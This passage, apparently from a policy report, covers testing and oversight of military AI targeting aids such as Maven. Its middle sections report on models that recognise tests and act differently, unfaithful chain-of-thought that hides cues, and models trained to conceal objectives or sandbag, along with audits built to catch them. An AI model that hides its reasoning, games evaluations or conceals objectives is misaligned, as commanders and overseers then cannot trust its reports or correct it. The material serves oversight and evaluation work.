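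Attributes and intent also differ in how long they last. Cohn and colleagues look for traits that stay stable as the situation changes, whereas a commander's intent applies to one operation and may be different next week. DARPA's call gives the changing nature of commander's intent as a reason not to build fixed priorities into an algorithm. Cohn's first small study included the priority that people give to mission success, but the later experiments measured other attributes. DARPA's *In the Moment*, the programme's current page, describes its question as whether alignment with individuals affects their willingness to delegate, which does not cover how the mission turns out.

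There is still a reasonable case for a system that resembles the commander. When the order doesn't cover a situation, a system that shares the commander's attitude to risk is more likely to do what the commander would have wanted than one with a vendor's defaults. But a system like the commander will also share the commander's blind spots, and the commander may trust it more because its mistakes seem sensible to them.

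*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should weigh how well the system's values match the delegator's against how accurate its beliefs are and which actions are available to it. Delegating to a system regardless of the problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its beliefs. On this view, a medic who hands a decision to the algorithm most similar to them has considered only one of the three factors.

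The simplest remedy for a headquarters is to have testers show officers unlabelled decisions by the model and by human staff and ask whether each one serves the written order, instead of asking which system the officers would delegate to. The superior who issued the order should judge some of the decisions too, because a commander may have misread the order, and a model that resembles him may make the same mistake.

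### How many clean trials are enough

Browne and Bailey suggest that a system might pass an alignment check if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. The amount of testing needed depends on how many recommendations the system will make.

Suppose the staff counts any recommendation that breaks a limit in the order as a failure, and runs 300 trials without one. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. The staff can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1 percent. A shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three, puts the upper limit at roughly 3/n after n clean trials.

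| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence | Failures that limit allows at 1,000 recommendations a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | about 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

These are upper limits, and the real rate could be zero. But a model that fails once in 200 recommendations, or five times a day, would still get through 300 trials without a failure about 22 percent of the time.

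The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 results, but if the model tends to fail on particular scenarios, those results provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials would. Rare situations need to be counted separately, because if only 15 of the 300 trials involve bridging equipment, the staff can only say that the failure rate in those cases is below about 18 percent. When the vendor updates the model, the old results no longer apply to the software in use.

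Most importantly, the limit holds only if the tests resemble operations. Trials with complete reports and clear weather provide very little evidence of how the model will rank on a night when half the sensors are down.

Ordinary code can often check whether a recommendation breaks a hard limit, so a staff can run thousands of trials. To test rank agreement, the commander has to judge the lists personally. At two minutes per list, 3,000 lists would take 100 hours, which no commander has. A staff will therefore normally test rankings on a smaller sample and have less evidence about them than about limits.

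### Models that recognise tests

Sampling also relies on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. A fixed scoring formula will, but some recent language models can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. Military test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented country names, unusually tidy reports or a dilemma with exactly two options.

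Chupilkin's models became much less likely to start a war when a sentence in the prompt announced a test. A staff can turn this into a paired case by running the same scenario with and without that sentence. If the ranking changes, the test results are a poor guide to the model's behaviour in use. An unchanged ranking is less informative, because the model may have treated both versions as tests. Scenarios built from old message traffic, with the duplicates, gaps and spelling mistakes left in, would give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

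Training can also make a test unreliable. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of behaviour in fictional dilemmas. This improved the models' scores on the test but not their behaviour in separate audits. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

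A vendor who receives the brigade's scenarios and trains the model until it passes may therefore deliver a model that has learned little beyond those scenarios. But when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that looked quite different from the training. Training that conveys reasons may carry over better than drilling on cases. Commander's intent rests on the same theory, but nobody has shown that such training works for military orders.

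The staff can check for this by giving the vendor only half of the scenarios. If the retrained model agrees with the commander's top choice in 95 percent of the scenarios the vendor saw and 70 percent of those it did not see, the lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model will agree with the commander in practice.

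## Examining a model's reasons, internals and data

A staff that finds its model ranking ten tanks above three bridging trucks also needs to know why. The cause determines whether changing a setting will fix the problem, and it gives some idea of what the model will do in untested situations. Examining more than the model's outputs is also useful because some language models behave differently when they recognise a test.

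### Weights that a staff can read

Simple ranking software is the easiest kind to inspect. The scoring program at the bridge gave a weight of 0.5 to confidence, 0.2 to relevance and 0.3 to quickness. It scored "destroy the bridge" at 0.97 and "investigate a possible demolition team" at 0.60. Anyone with the weights can split that lead of 0.37 into its parts:

- Confidence: 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.195
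- Relevance: 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.010
- Quickness: 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.165

More than half of the lead comes from how easy a bridge is to recognise. This explanation is exact because the score is just the sum.

The staff can also vary one weight to see when the order changes. Suppose they raise the weight on relevance, r, and keep the other two in their original ratio of five to three. The distant parked trucks' score then exceeds the demolition team's by about 0.406 × (1 − r) − 0.70 × r, which reaches zero when r is about 0.37. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore not have changed the order.

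Varying one weight at a time can miss effects that appear only when two change together. But three weights that add up to 1 have only 66 combinations in steps of 0.1, so a computer can try them all. The relevance ratings are harder to inspect, because they come from a learned model with no short list of weights to read.

### Heat maps for image models

For an image model, feature attribution estimates how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. Software usually displays the estimates as a heat map over the picture. One simple method covers a small patch, runs the model again and records how far the score falls.

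Suppose a model gives an image of a truck a score of 0.90 for "bridging equipment". Covering the load with a grey patch lowers the score to 0.30, while covering the cab lowers it only to 0.85 and covering the riverbank only to 0.88. A map of these drops is therefore brightest over the load, where an analyst would also look.

But the map shows where the model's evidence is without identifying it. If every bridging truck in the training images had a green tarpaulin and every other truck a grey one, a model that had learned only the colour would produce much the same map. It would identify this truck correctly but would also mistake a flour truck under a green tarpaulin for a bridging truck. An analyst who saw the map would probably trust the model more, without good reason. Testing the model on an image of that flour truck would be a better check.

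A map can also leave out things that matter. If the model can recognise the truck from either its load or its long chassis, covering one of them changes the score little, and the map marks neither. Other methods calculate how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Some of their maps mostly trace the outlines of objects, which looks convincing whatever the model has learned. A vendor can check for this by scrambling the model's weights and drawing the map again. If the map barely changes, it doesn't show what the model learned.

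Even a good heat map explains only a label. It can't tell a commander whether the truck should rank above the tanks.

### Written reasoning and the real cause

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. But the reasoning is also text that the model generated, and the answer may depend on something that never appears in it. An officer who reads the reasoning will naturally take it as the cause of the recommendation, even when it isn't.

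Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways in which it can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
| --- | --- |
| The model arrives at the answer first, and the reasoning justifies it afterwards | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter the reasoning, and check whether the answer gets worse |
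| The choice of words carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice | Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, and check whether the answer gets worse |

In most of the published experiments, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and look for the hint in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues did this with two models in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their experiment the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of such cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

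Young repeated the test with 498 multiple-choice questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 79.4 percent of cases when it was a stolen answer key, 53.9 percent when it was a professor's opinion, and 35.5 percent when it was a statement that the model had given the same answer before. A headquarters could easily supply hints like the last two, such as the general's known opinion or the software's own recommendation from the day before.

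The rates also depend on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young's suggested explanations are that the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed and the standard for acknowledgement was looser. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. None of these percentages is a good estimate for a particular military system.

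By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. An officer who sees only the final recommendation would therefore miss most of these influences.

In a decision-support system, many influences on a model's answer arrive in retrieved reports instead of the officer's request. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the source of an influence affects how often a model's reasoning discloses it. They asked 15 open-weight models about contested questions, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of a user's leanings. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it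 either summarised the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. Among answers that matched the preference, the researchers counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer.

All 15 models recorded it less often when the evidence came through a tool rather than a message, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points. The study may overstate the problem, because answers matched the preference only about half the time, and some of those matches could have been chance. Still, every model showed the gap, and military software would get most of its information through tools.

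Some researchers think the planted-cue test sets the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a mention doesn't prove the hint influenced the answer, since a model may bring it up only in a final check. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether a hint may slightly bias many sentences, none of which looks wrong by itself. Its experiments restart the model from different points in the reasoning to see how the answers shift.

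A staff can use a simpler version, running the model with and without a particular detail. Suppose a file includes a remark that the division commander worries most about tanks. The model recommends striking the tanks in 70 of 100 runs with the remark and in 30 of 100 without it. The remark evidently affects the recommendation, whether or not the model's written reasoning mentions it. The written reasoning is still useful because it suggests which details to remove and test.

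Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less useful with newer models. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". The model can also complete many more tasks without written reasoning, and it has more control over what its reasoning contains. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning is still legible.

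Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon could require vendors to supply reasoning that is both readable and faithful. A buyer can check readability by reading a sample of the reasoning, but faithfulness would be much harder to establish, since Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers reports a comprehensive set of tests for it.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

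An explanation improves decisions only if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose officers review 100 good and 100 bad recommendations. Without explanations, they accept 70 of the good ones and 40 of the bad ones. With explanations, they accept 90 good ones and 60 bad ones. The officers are more confident and use more of the good advice, but they make 70 mistakes either way.

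The evidence from soldiers doesn't settle which effect is more common. In the Israeli experiments with a replica targeting system, explanations made participants less averse to the system's advice and more thoughtful about it. This result is encouraging, but being less averse to advice helps only when the advice is good.

Gema and colleagues measured the benefit of written reasoning more directly, but with AI models as the readers. Two models tried to detect answers that followed a user's preference, with and without access to the reasoning. The reasoning detectably helped the newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the preference was in the user's message. It helped the older GPT-4o-mini whether or not the preference was there. The setting where GPT-5.6-Luna showed no detectable benefit is the one that most resembles military use.

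A headquarters could run the same comparison with its own officers. It would include some recommendations it knows to be wrong, give explanations to half the officers, and count how many of the wrong recommendations each group rejects. Asking the officers whether the explanations helped would mostly measure their confidence.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether researchers could find an objective that colleagues had hidden in a language model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the model. Developers first trained it on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained the model to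 exploit the flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the three teams with the model's weights and samples of its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, so differences in skill could also explain the result.

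Some of the methods were fragile. In one, researchers have a model continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour instead of answering as the assistant. This revealed something about the flaws in 11.4 percent of samples from the original model but almost never worked on the replica.

Looking inside the replica was more promising. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one theme. One feature was active when the replica exploited different flaws, from needless decimals to film recommendations. But it also responded to chemistry, so an auditor who didn't already know the objective might have overlooked it. The researchers weren't sure that finding the feature would have helped.

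People can't repeat such a search once they know the answer, so Anthropic also built AI agents to do it. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and many agents working in parallel found it in 42 percent. The most important tools were those for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals.

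*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such tools more broadly on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but not to others. An agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses at the hidden behaviour was right. It did so in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation. With the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied texts for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58 percent, more than with any tool that read the model's internals. On the hardest group of models to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 percent. The agent ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, so today's best models would probably do better.

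Britain's AI Security Institute came to nearly the opposite conclusion about tools in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. One team trained models to underperform deliberately on tests, and another tried ten ways to catch them. Methods that relied on outputs largely failed, while methods that read internals were more promising but prone to false alarms. The conclusions probably differ because the models were hiding different things. An auditor who asks the right question will see a political preference in some of the answers, but a deliberate mistake looks like any other mistake.

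Audits have done better against models that don't hide what they're doing. In a study by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models. They identified all three that developers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and didn't flag the two harmless ones.

These detection rates limit what a clean audit can establish. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden preference, and audits find 58 percent of them with no false alarms. Of the 942 models that pass, 42 still have the preference, so the chance that a given model has it falls from 10 percent before the audit to about 4.5 percent after it passes. If audits find only 22 percent, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

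### Audits of a classified system

The basic design of these experiments would work well for a classified system. A force could train a copy of its model to favour tanks over bridging trucks, give it to the auditors without telling them about the change, and see whether they notice. That would show how far to trust those auditors when they report no problems.

The auditors would then have an easier job with the real model in one respect, because most unwanted military preferences are probably accidents that nobody has trained the model to conceal. But *AuditBench* warns that behaviours from narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely, so a preference the model picked up from its general training could be harder to find than the planted one.

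Access would be a bigger obstacle, because the vendor may hold the language model's weights and training data. The AI Security Institute notes that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. Auditing agents that run on commercial servers can't examine secret material, so the force would need an approved model inside the classified network. Published work on internals also relies heavily on open models such as Llama, for which researchers have already built sparse autoencoders. Someone would have to build new ones for a proprietary model.

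### Tracing a recommendation to its sources

An audit of a model won't find a false entry in the database that feeds it. Data tracing addresses that problem by linking each fact behind a recommendation to its source, the source's date, the last human review and any dissenting notes. For a strike on the bridging trucks, an invented trace might look like this:

| Fact | Source | Last human review | Dissent |
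| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three trucks carry bridging equipment | Drone video, 06:10 today | Analyst, 06:25 today | None |
| They are heading for the ferry landing | Radar track, 06:40 today | None | None |
| The farmhouse at the landing is empty | List of residents, nine days old | Duty officer, eight days ago | A scout saw lights there last night |

The third fact needs to be checked again. A single "last updated" time for the whole recommendation would hide this, because it would probably show 06:40. The screen should show the oldest date among the facts the strike depends on.

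In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) propose measuring traceability as the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence. This is easy to count, but a complete chain can lead to a bad source. At Minab, a chain that ended at the old database entry would have counted as complete, because the analyst's note was in an unlinked tool. A trace can show dissent only if the system searches where people record it.

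A trace should also show when reports share a source. Three reports that rely on the same satellite image are one piece of evidence, even if they come from different agencies.

Language models can cite documents that had no effect on the answer, so ordinary code should log which documents the model received instead of leaving the model to list them. Staff can test whether a source mattered by removing it and running the request several times. If the recommendation stays the same, either the source had little influence or other documents contained the same information.

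### Pfaff's three measures of fit

In *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that commanders don't need a complete explanation of how a system works. They already use tools they don't fully understand, within a profession that checks and challenges results. But Pfaff doesn't think a record of accuracy is enough, because it gives little assurance in a new situation. Results can also mislead, since a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation.

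He would instead assess how well the people, software and data together fit the situation they are working in. His 13 measures fall into three groups:

| Kind of fit | Pfaff's measures | A question at the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representational: is the picture accurate and usable? | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; detection of anomalies and trends; representation of uncertainty; intelligibility | Does the screen show how old the farmhouse report is? |
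| Inferential: do the system's explanations hold up? | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; action-guiding value | What else could explain why the tanks are driving away? |
| Adaptive: does the output support good decisions and improve with feedback? | Output quality; feedback responsiveness; reassessment capacity | Does the ranking change when scouts report a second crossing site? |

For detecting anomalies, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines missed objects and false alarms in one number. The model that flagged 29 vehicles, including nine of the ten that carried bridging equipment, would score 2 × 9/(29 + 10) = 0.46 out of 1. F1 gives a missed vehicle and a false alarm equal weight, so it suits a commander only if both do equal harm.

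Assessing plausibility takes more judgment. Officers list competing explanations and score how well each accounts for the evidence. Suppose the software reports that the tanks are retreating. That fits their direction of travel, but not the approaching bridging trucks or a burst of radio traffic at a crossing site further north. If each fact counts as plus one when it fits an explanation and minus one when it doesn't, "retreating" scores −1, while "moving to cross further north" fits all three and scores 3. The exercise is useful even if the scores are crude, because it makes the staff consider an explanation the software didn't offer.

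Pfaff sets no passing scores for his measures, and several of them depend on the staff's own opinion. He also wants evaluators to measure cognitive resonance, a term he takes from other researchers for how closely recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. This measure could reward flattery, since Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a system may understate expected civilian harm because its users want a low number, and such a system could score well on resonance. Comparing recommendations with the written order would be safer.

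The adaptive measures are the hardest to apply before an operation. Pfaff concedes that nobody can fully judge the quality of a decision until the force has carried it out. He therefore proposes that commanders and staffs rescore every measure in each cycle and track how the scores change.

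## Checks while the system is in use

Tests and audits before deployment cover one version of the software, one enemy and one order. All three can change within a week.

Enemy forces adapt once they see what draws fire. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because crews camouflage them. At the river, a model that found nine in ten bridging trucks on Monday may find only four in ten after their drivers cover them with hay.

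The mission changes too. The brigade has to stop anyone from crossing the river until noon on Friday, but on Saturday it may attack across the same river. Using a model that still ranks the landing sites as targets would then hinder the brigade's own attack.

Vendors also replace the software itself. The Pentagon swapped the language model inside Maven during the war against Iran, after its dispute with Anthropic. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Users' preferences and the models' speed don't show whether the new models put the same targets first. Civilian firms have learned that models aren't interchangeable. In a survey reported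 in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), 70 percent of respondents whose company had replaced a model in a live application said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering.

A staff can limit the work of retesting by giving the old and new versions of the model the same recent reports and having the commander read only the lists on which their top choices differ. If the top choices differ on 30 of 500 lists, reading those 30 takes an hour at two minutes each. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and it requires spare computers cleared for secret data. A senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges.

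CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context a staff may use such software, and that units certify regularly. A new order or software version should probably also trigger a retest, even if the next certification isn't due yet.

### Comparing the software with people

In parallel running, a human staff works without using the software while the software processes the same reports, and nobody acts on the software's output. Officers then study the differences between the staff's results and the software's. Because the staff works from the raw reports, the comparison can reveal omissions, such as a truck that never appeared on the software's screen.

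Parallel running also takes the most staff time of any check, because the software saves no time while people are doing the same work. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the war against Iran. Suppose a human team needs ten person-hours to develop one target from scratch. Duplicating only 5 percent of the targets would take 170 person-hours a day, or about 14 people on 12-hour shifts. A force could staff that for one sector, or for the first weeks with a new model, but it may no longer have the tools to develop targets without the software. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Parallel running also fails when people and software rely on the same false record, as at Minab, where both would have listed the site as a naval base.

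In a version that takes less work, an officer ranks a small random sample before seeing the machine's ranking. The officer has to work from the raw reports, not the software's shortlist.

Suppose the software puts the wrong item first on 2 percent of its lists, and an officer ranks 20 lists a day. The chance that a day's sample contains at least one bad list is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. Over a week it rises to 94 percent. By then, a headquarters that handles 340 lists a day will have received nearly 50 bad ones. Sampling therefore works well for finding a persistent fault but poorly for stopping a particular mistake. Heavier sampling helps where mistakes do the most harm, such as in strikes near houses.

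Neither method measures whether reviewers are paying attention. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who described the time operators have to review a target as "exceedingly small". A headquarters can test how its reviewers use that time by inserting cases with known answers, much as airport X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a gun to the scan of a real bag.

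Suppose a staff inserts 40 wrong recommendations in a week and the reviewers reject 28 of them, or 70 percent. If the reviewers also correctly reject 21 real recommendations, there were probably about 30 real mistakes that week, of which they missed nine. At three minutes per case, reviewing the 40 insertions takes two hours.

The estimate of nine holds only if the inserted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. A good one would be a building whose old entry looks plausible but is contradicted by a recent image one click away. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the inserted mistakes, or become unusually alert because there are so many. The worst failure would be a real strike on an invented target, so ordinary code has to remove every inserted case before it can reach a unit.

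### Drift alerts and limits on the age of data

A drift alert compares the software's current inputs or rankings with those from a period when it worked well. Suppose one in ten vehicles across the river was an engineering vehicle during testing. If drones film 400 vehicles a day, the software should report about 40 engineering vehicles, and normal variation would keep the number between 28 and 52 on most days. If it reports only 19, the enemy may have withdrawn its engineers or covered their trucks with hay, and someone has to check the raw footage to find out which.

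These alerts take almost no staff time until they go off. But if a program watches 50 quantities, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm per day, the staff will get a false alarm every two days on average and may start to ignore the alerts. Drift alerts also miss anything that was wrong from the start, such as the Minab entry, which had been stable for years. And they can miss a ranking that should have changed when the commander changed the order, because the inputs and the ranking may both stay the same.

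An age limit on data, under which a fact expires unless someone confirms it again, is better suited to stable mistakes. The limit should depend on the fact: minutes for a truck's position, days for the number of people in a house, and months for a building's use.

Checking buildings takes a modest amount of time if the staff spreads the work out. To confirm each of 1,000 buildings every 90 days, the staff has to check about 11 a day, which takes less than three hours at 15 minutes each. If 2 percent of buildings change use each year and every confirmation catches the change, only two or three entries will be wrong at any time, compared with about 183 after ten years without checks.

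A reviewer can get around the time limit, though, by confirming an entry without new evidence. The limit should therefore run from the date of the newest image or report, not the date of the review.

### Comparing results with predictions

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the U.S. government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards" rather than in whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies current practice can make the same mistakes faster.

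The staff has to write down the software's prediction beforehand to be able to check it afterwards. For the strike on the bridging trucks, the staff might record that two civilians are at risk and that the enemy will need a day to bring up more equipment. The staff can learn little about the software from one result but may learn a lot from a hundred. If the software predicted a total of ten civilian deaths across 100 strikes and investigators found 30, its estimates are much too low, even if each looked reasonable.

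This check can catch faults that no other check catches, including a false record or a badly chosen proxy. It comes too late for the first victims, and finding out who was in a building may take weeks. The people who assess the damage may trust the same database as those who chose the target. The staff also has to log which recommendations came from software. The U.S. military apparently can't reconstruct this for some of its strikes.

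Predictions should also cover whether the strikes will achieve the campaign's purpose. Feldstein says current systems mainly generate as many targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes bring success. According to an Axios report cited by O'Connor, Admiral Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Iran was still attacking American forces in November. If a headquarters had predicted what the first 5,000 strikes would achieve, it could have compared that prediction with events long before the list ran out.

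### Maven after Minab

*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September 2026 that helps to explain the "overreliance on AI" behind the school strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that some users had expected Maven to flag stale records and contradictions, though it isn't clear why. Staff entered the Minab site along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", so if the officials are right, these users were relying on a check that didn't exist.

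Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays further Bloomberg reporting:

- Maven can now reassess the intelligence underlying a target.
- It flags anomalies and inconsistencies, and helps analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian.
- Analysts get more open-source data about civilian activity near a target.
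- Staff follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but neither account gives the number caught or an estimate of how many bad records the functions miss. The force could measure how many they miss by planting false entries in a test copy of the database.

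The obvious objection is that one automated system now checks another. Some arithmetic shows when this is a problem. Suppose reviewers working alone miss half of all false records:

| Software check catches | False records missed if reviewers stay as careful | False records missed if reviewers now catch only a tenth of what reaches them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 18% |
| 40% | 30% | 54% |
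| Nothing | 50% | 90% |

A good automated check is worth having even if it makes people less careful. A mediocre one can leave the force worse off than having no check, and the worst case is a check that people believe is in place but doesn't exist.

A check also needs a source other than the database it is checking, because comparing an entry with the same database cannot reveal an error. The new open-source data are therefore probably the most valuable change, since the Minab school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. However, an enemy could publish false information online, such as listing an ammunition depot as a clinic.

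That possibility is one reason to accept that Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it could, one false listing might remove a real depot from every system that uses them. But the limitation also means that a wrong record stays wrong after Maven flags it, and staff who use the database through another tool may never see the flag. The flag should therefore stay attached to the database entry until a person has decided whether the entry is wrong.

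There are also fewer people to investigate flags, and raising more of them will do little good if nobody has time to look into them. Torpey reports that before the strike Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site. According to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the strategy behind that work called for real-time mapping of where civilians were, and the Trump administration ended the strategy in 2025.

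### Warnings and stops

An advisory warning lets the process continue unless someone intervenes, while a blocking check stops it until someone releases it. Maven's new flags appear to be advisory, since Pentagon officials stress that the system doesn't remove targets by itself. The messages that commanders reportedly bypassed before Minab were also advisory.

Warnings are easy to ignore, partly because most of them are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have incorrect records. A check flags 16 of them, but it also flags 49 (5 percent) of the 980 targets with correct records, so only about one flag in four is right. A busy officer who has just dismissed three false alarms may well dismiss the fourth flag, even if it is right. If each flag stops the strike until someone has spent 15 minutes reviewing it, the 65 flags take about 16 hours, or one shift for two people. That time is well spent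 to avoid 16 mistakes if the targets are buildings that will still be there the next day.

Stopping a strike can do much more harm when forces or civilians are under attack. Suppose howitzers are shelling townspeople on the north road, and a check stops a strike on the howitzers because the list of residents for a nearby farmhouse is nine days old. There is a one-in-four chance that four people are still in the house and would die, so the expected toll of the strike is one civilian. If the shelling kills two people on the road during the 15 minutes it takes to check, the delay leads to more deaths than the strike would be expected to cause. Stops can also fail when the person who could release them is out of contact. And if officers release nearly every stop without looking, stops work no better than warnings and add an extra click.

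This kind of arithmetic can't override the law. Customary law requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the attack would be unlawful. The arithmetic is useful before that point, when the staff only has doubts.

In *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, Brian Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should trigger a suspension of the whole system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson compares this to the "error budget" of software engineers, who stop new releases when a service fails too often. But engineers normally keep the service running, so the comparison better supports a freeze on expansion. Maven instead grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, while the Minab investigation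 remained unpublished.

Suspending the system would be the right choice if the fault is likely to recur and the staff can still work without the software. Otherwise, tired staff may end up doing the same work by hand with the same database. The Red Cross recommends a more flexible approach: retesting or suspending a system when concerns about its reliability, safety or legality emerge. This leaves more room for judgment, but it also makes it easier to do nothing.

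For a single recommendation, the choice depends mostly on whether the action can be undone and how much time there is:

| | Time to check | No time to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Can be undone**, such as sending a drone to another crossing | Warn, and let the officer decide | Act, and review the log later |
| **Can't be undone**, such as a strike | Stop until someone has seen fresh evidence | Stop only at limits the commander set beforehand, and warn about the rest |

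Real cases don't always stay in one category. A drone is easy to recall, but the trucks it would have detected may cross before it returns. A decision about a warehouse can wait until tomorrow unless someone is loading missiles into trucks outside.

Headquarters also cause some of their own time pressure. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the first day, with more than 1,000 targets, left less time for further confirmation at Minab. Commanders had some reason for that pace, because aircraft and missile launchers move once a war starts, but a building stays where it is. A limit that blocked strikes based on old data would have delayed the strike on the school until someone opened a recent image, while strikes on mobile targets went ahead.

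## Who must check, and what access they need

These checks happen only if somebody has a duty to run them and enough access to the software to do so. American policy sets detailed duties for weapons that choose their own targets, but far fewer for software that recommends targets to a person.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must test them realistically against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. The people who work with a weapon must be able to audit its data sources. Before most fully autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must confirm, among other things, that someone is watching for changes in the environment,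 the data and the weapon's use.

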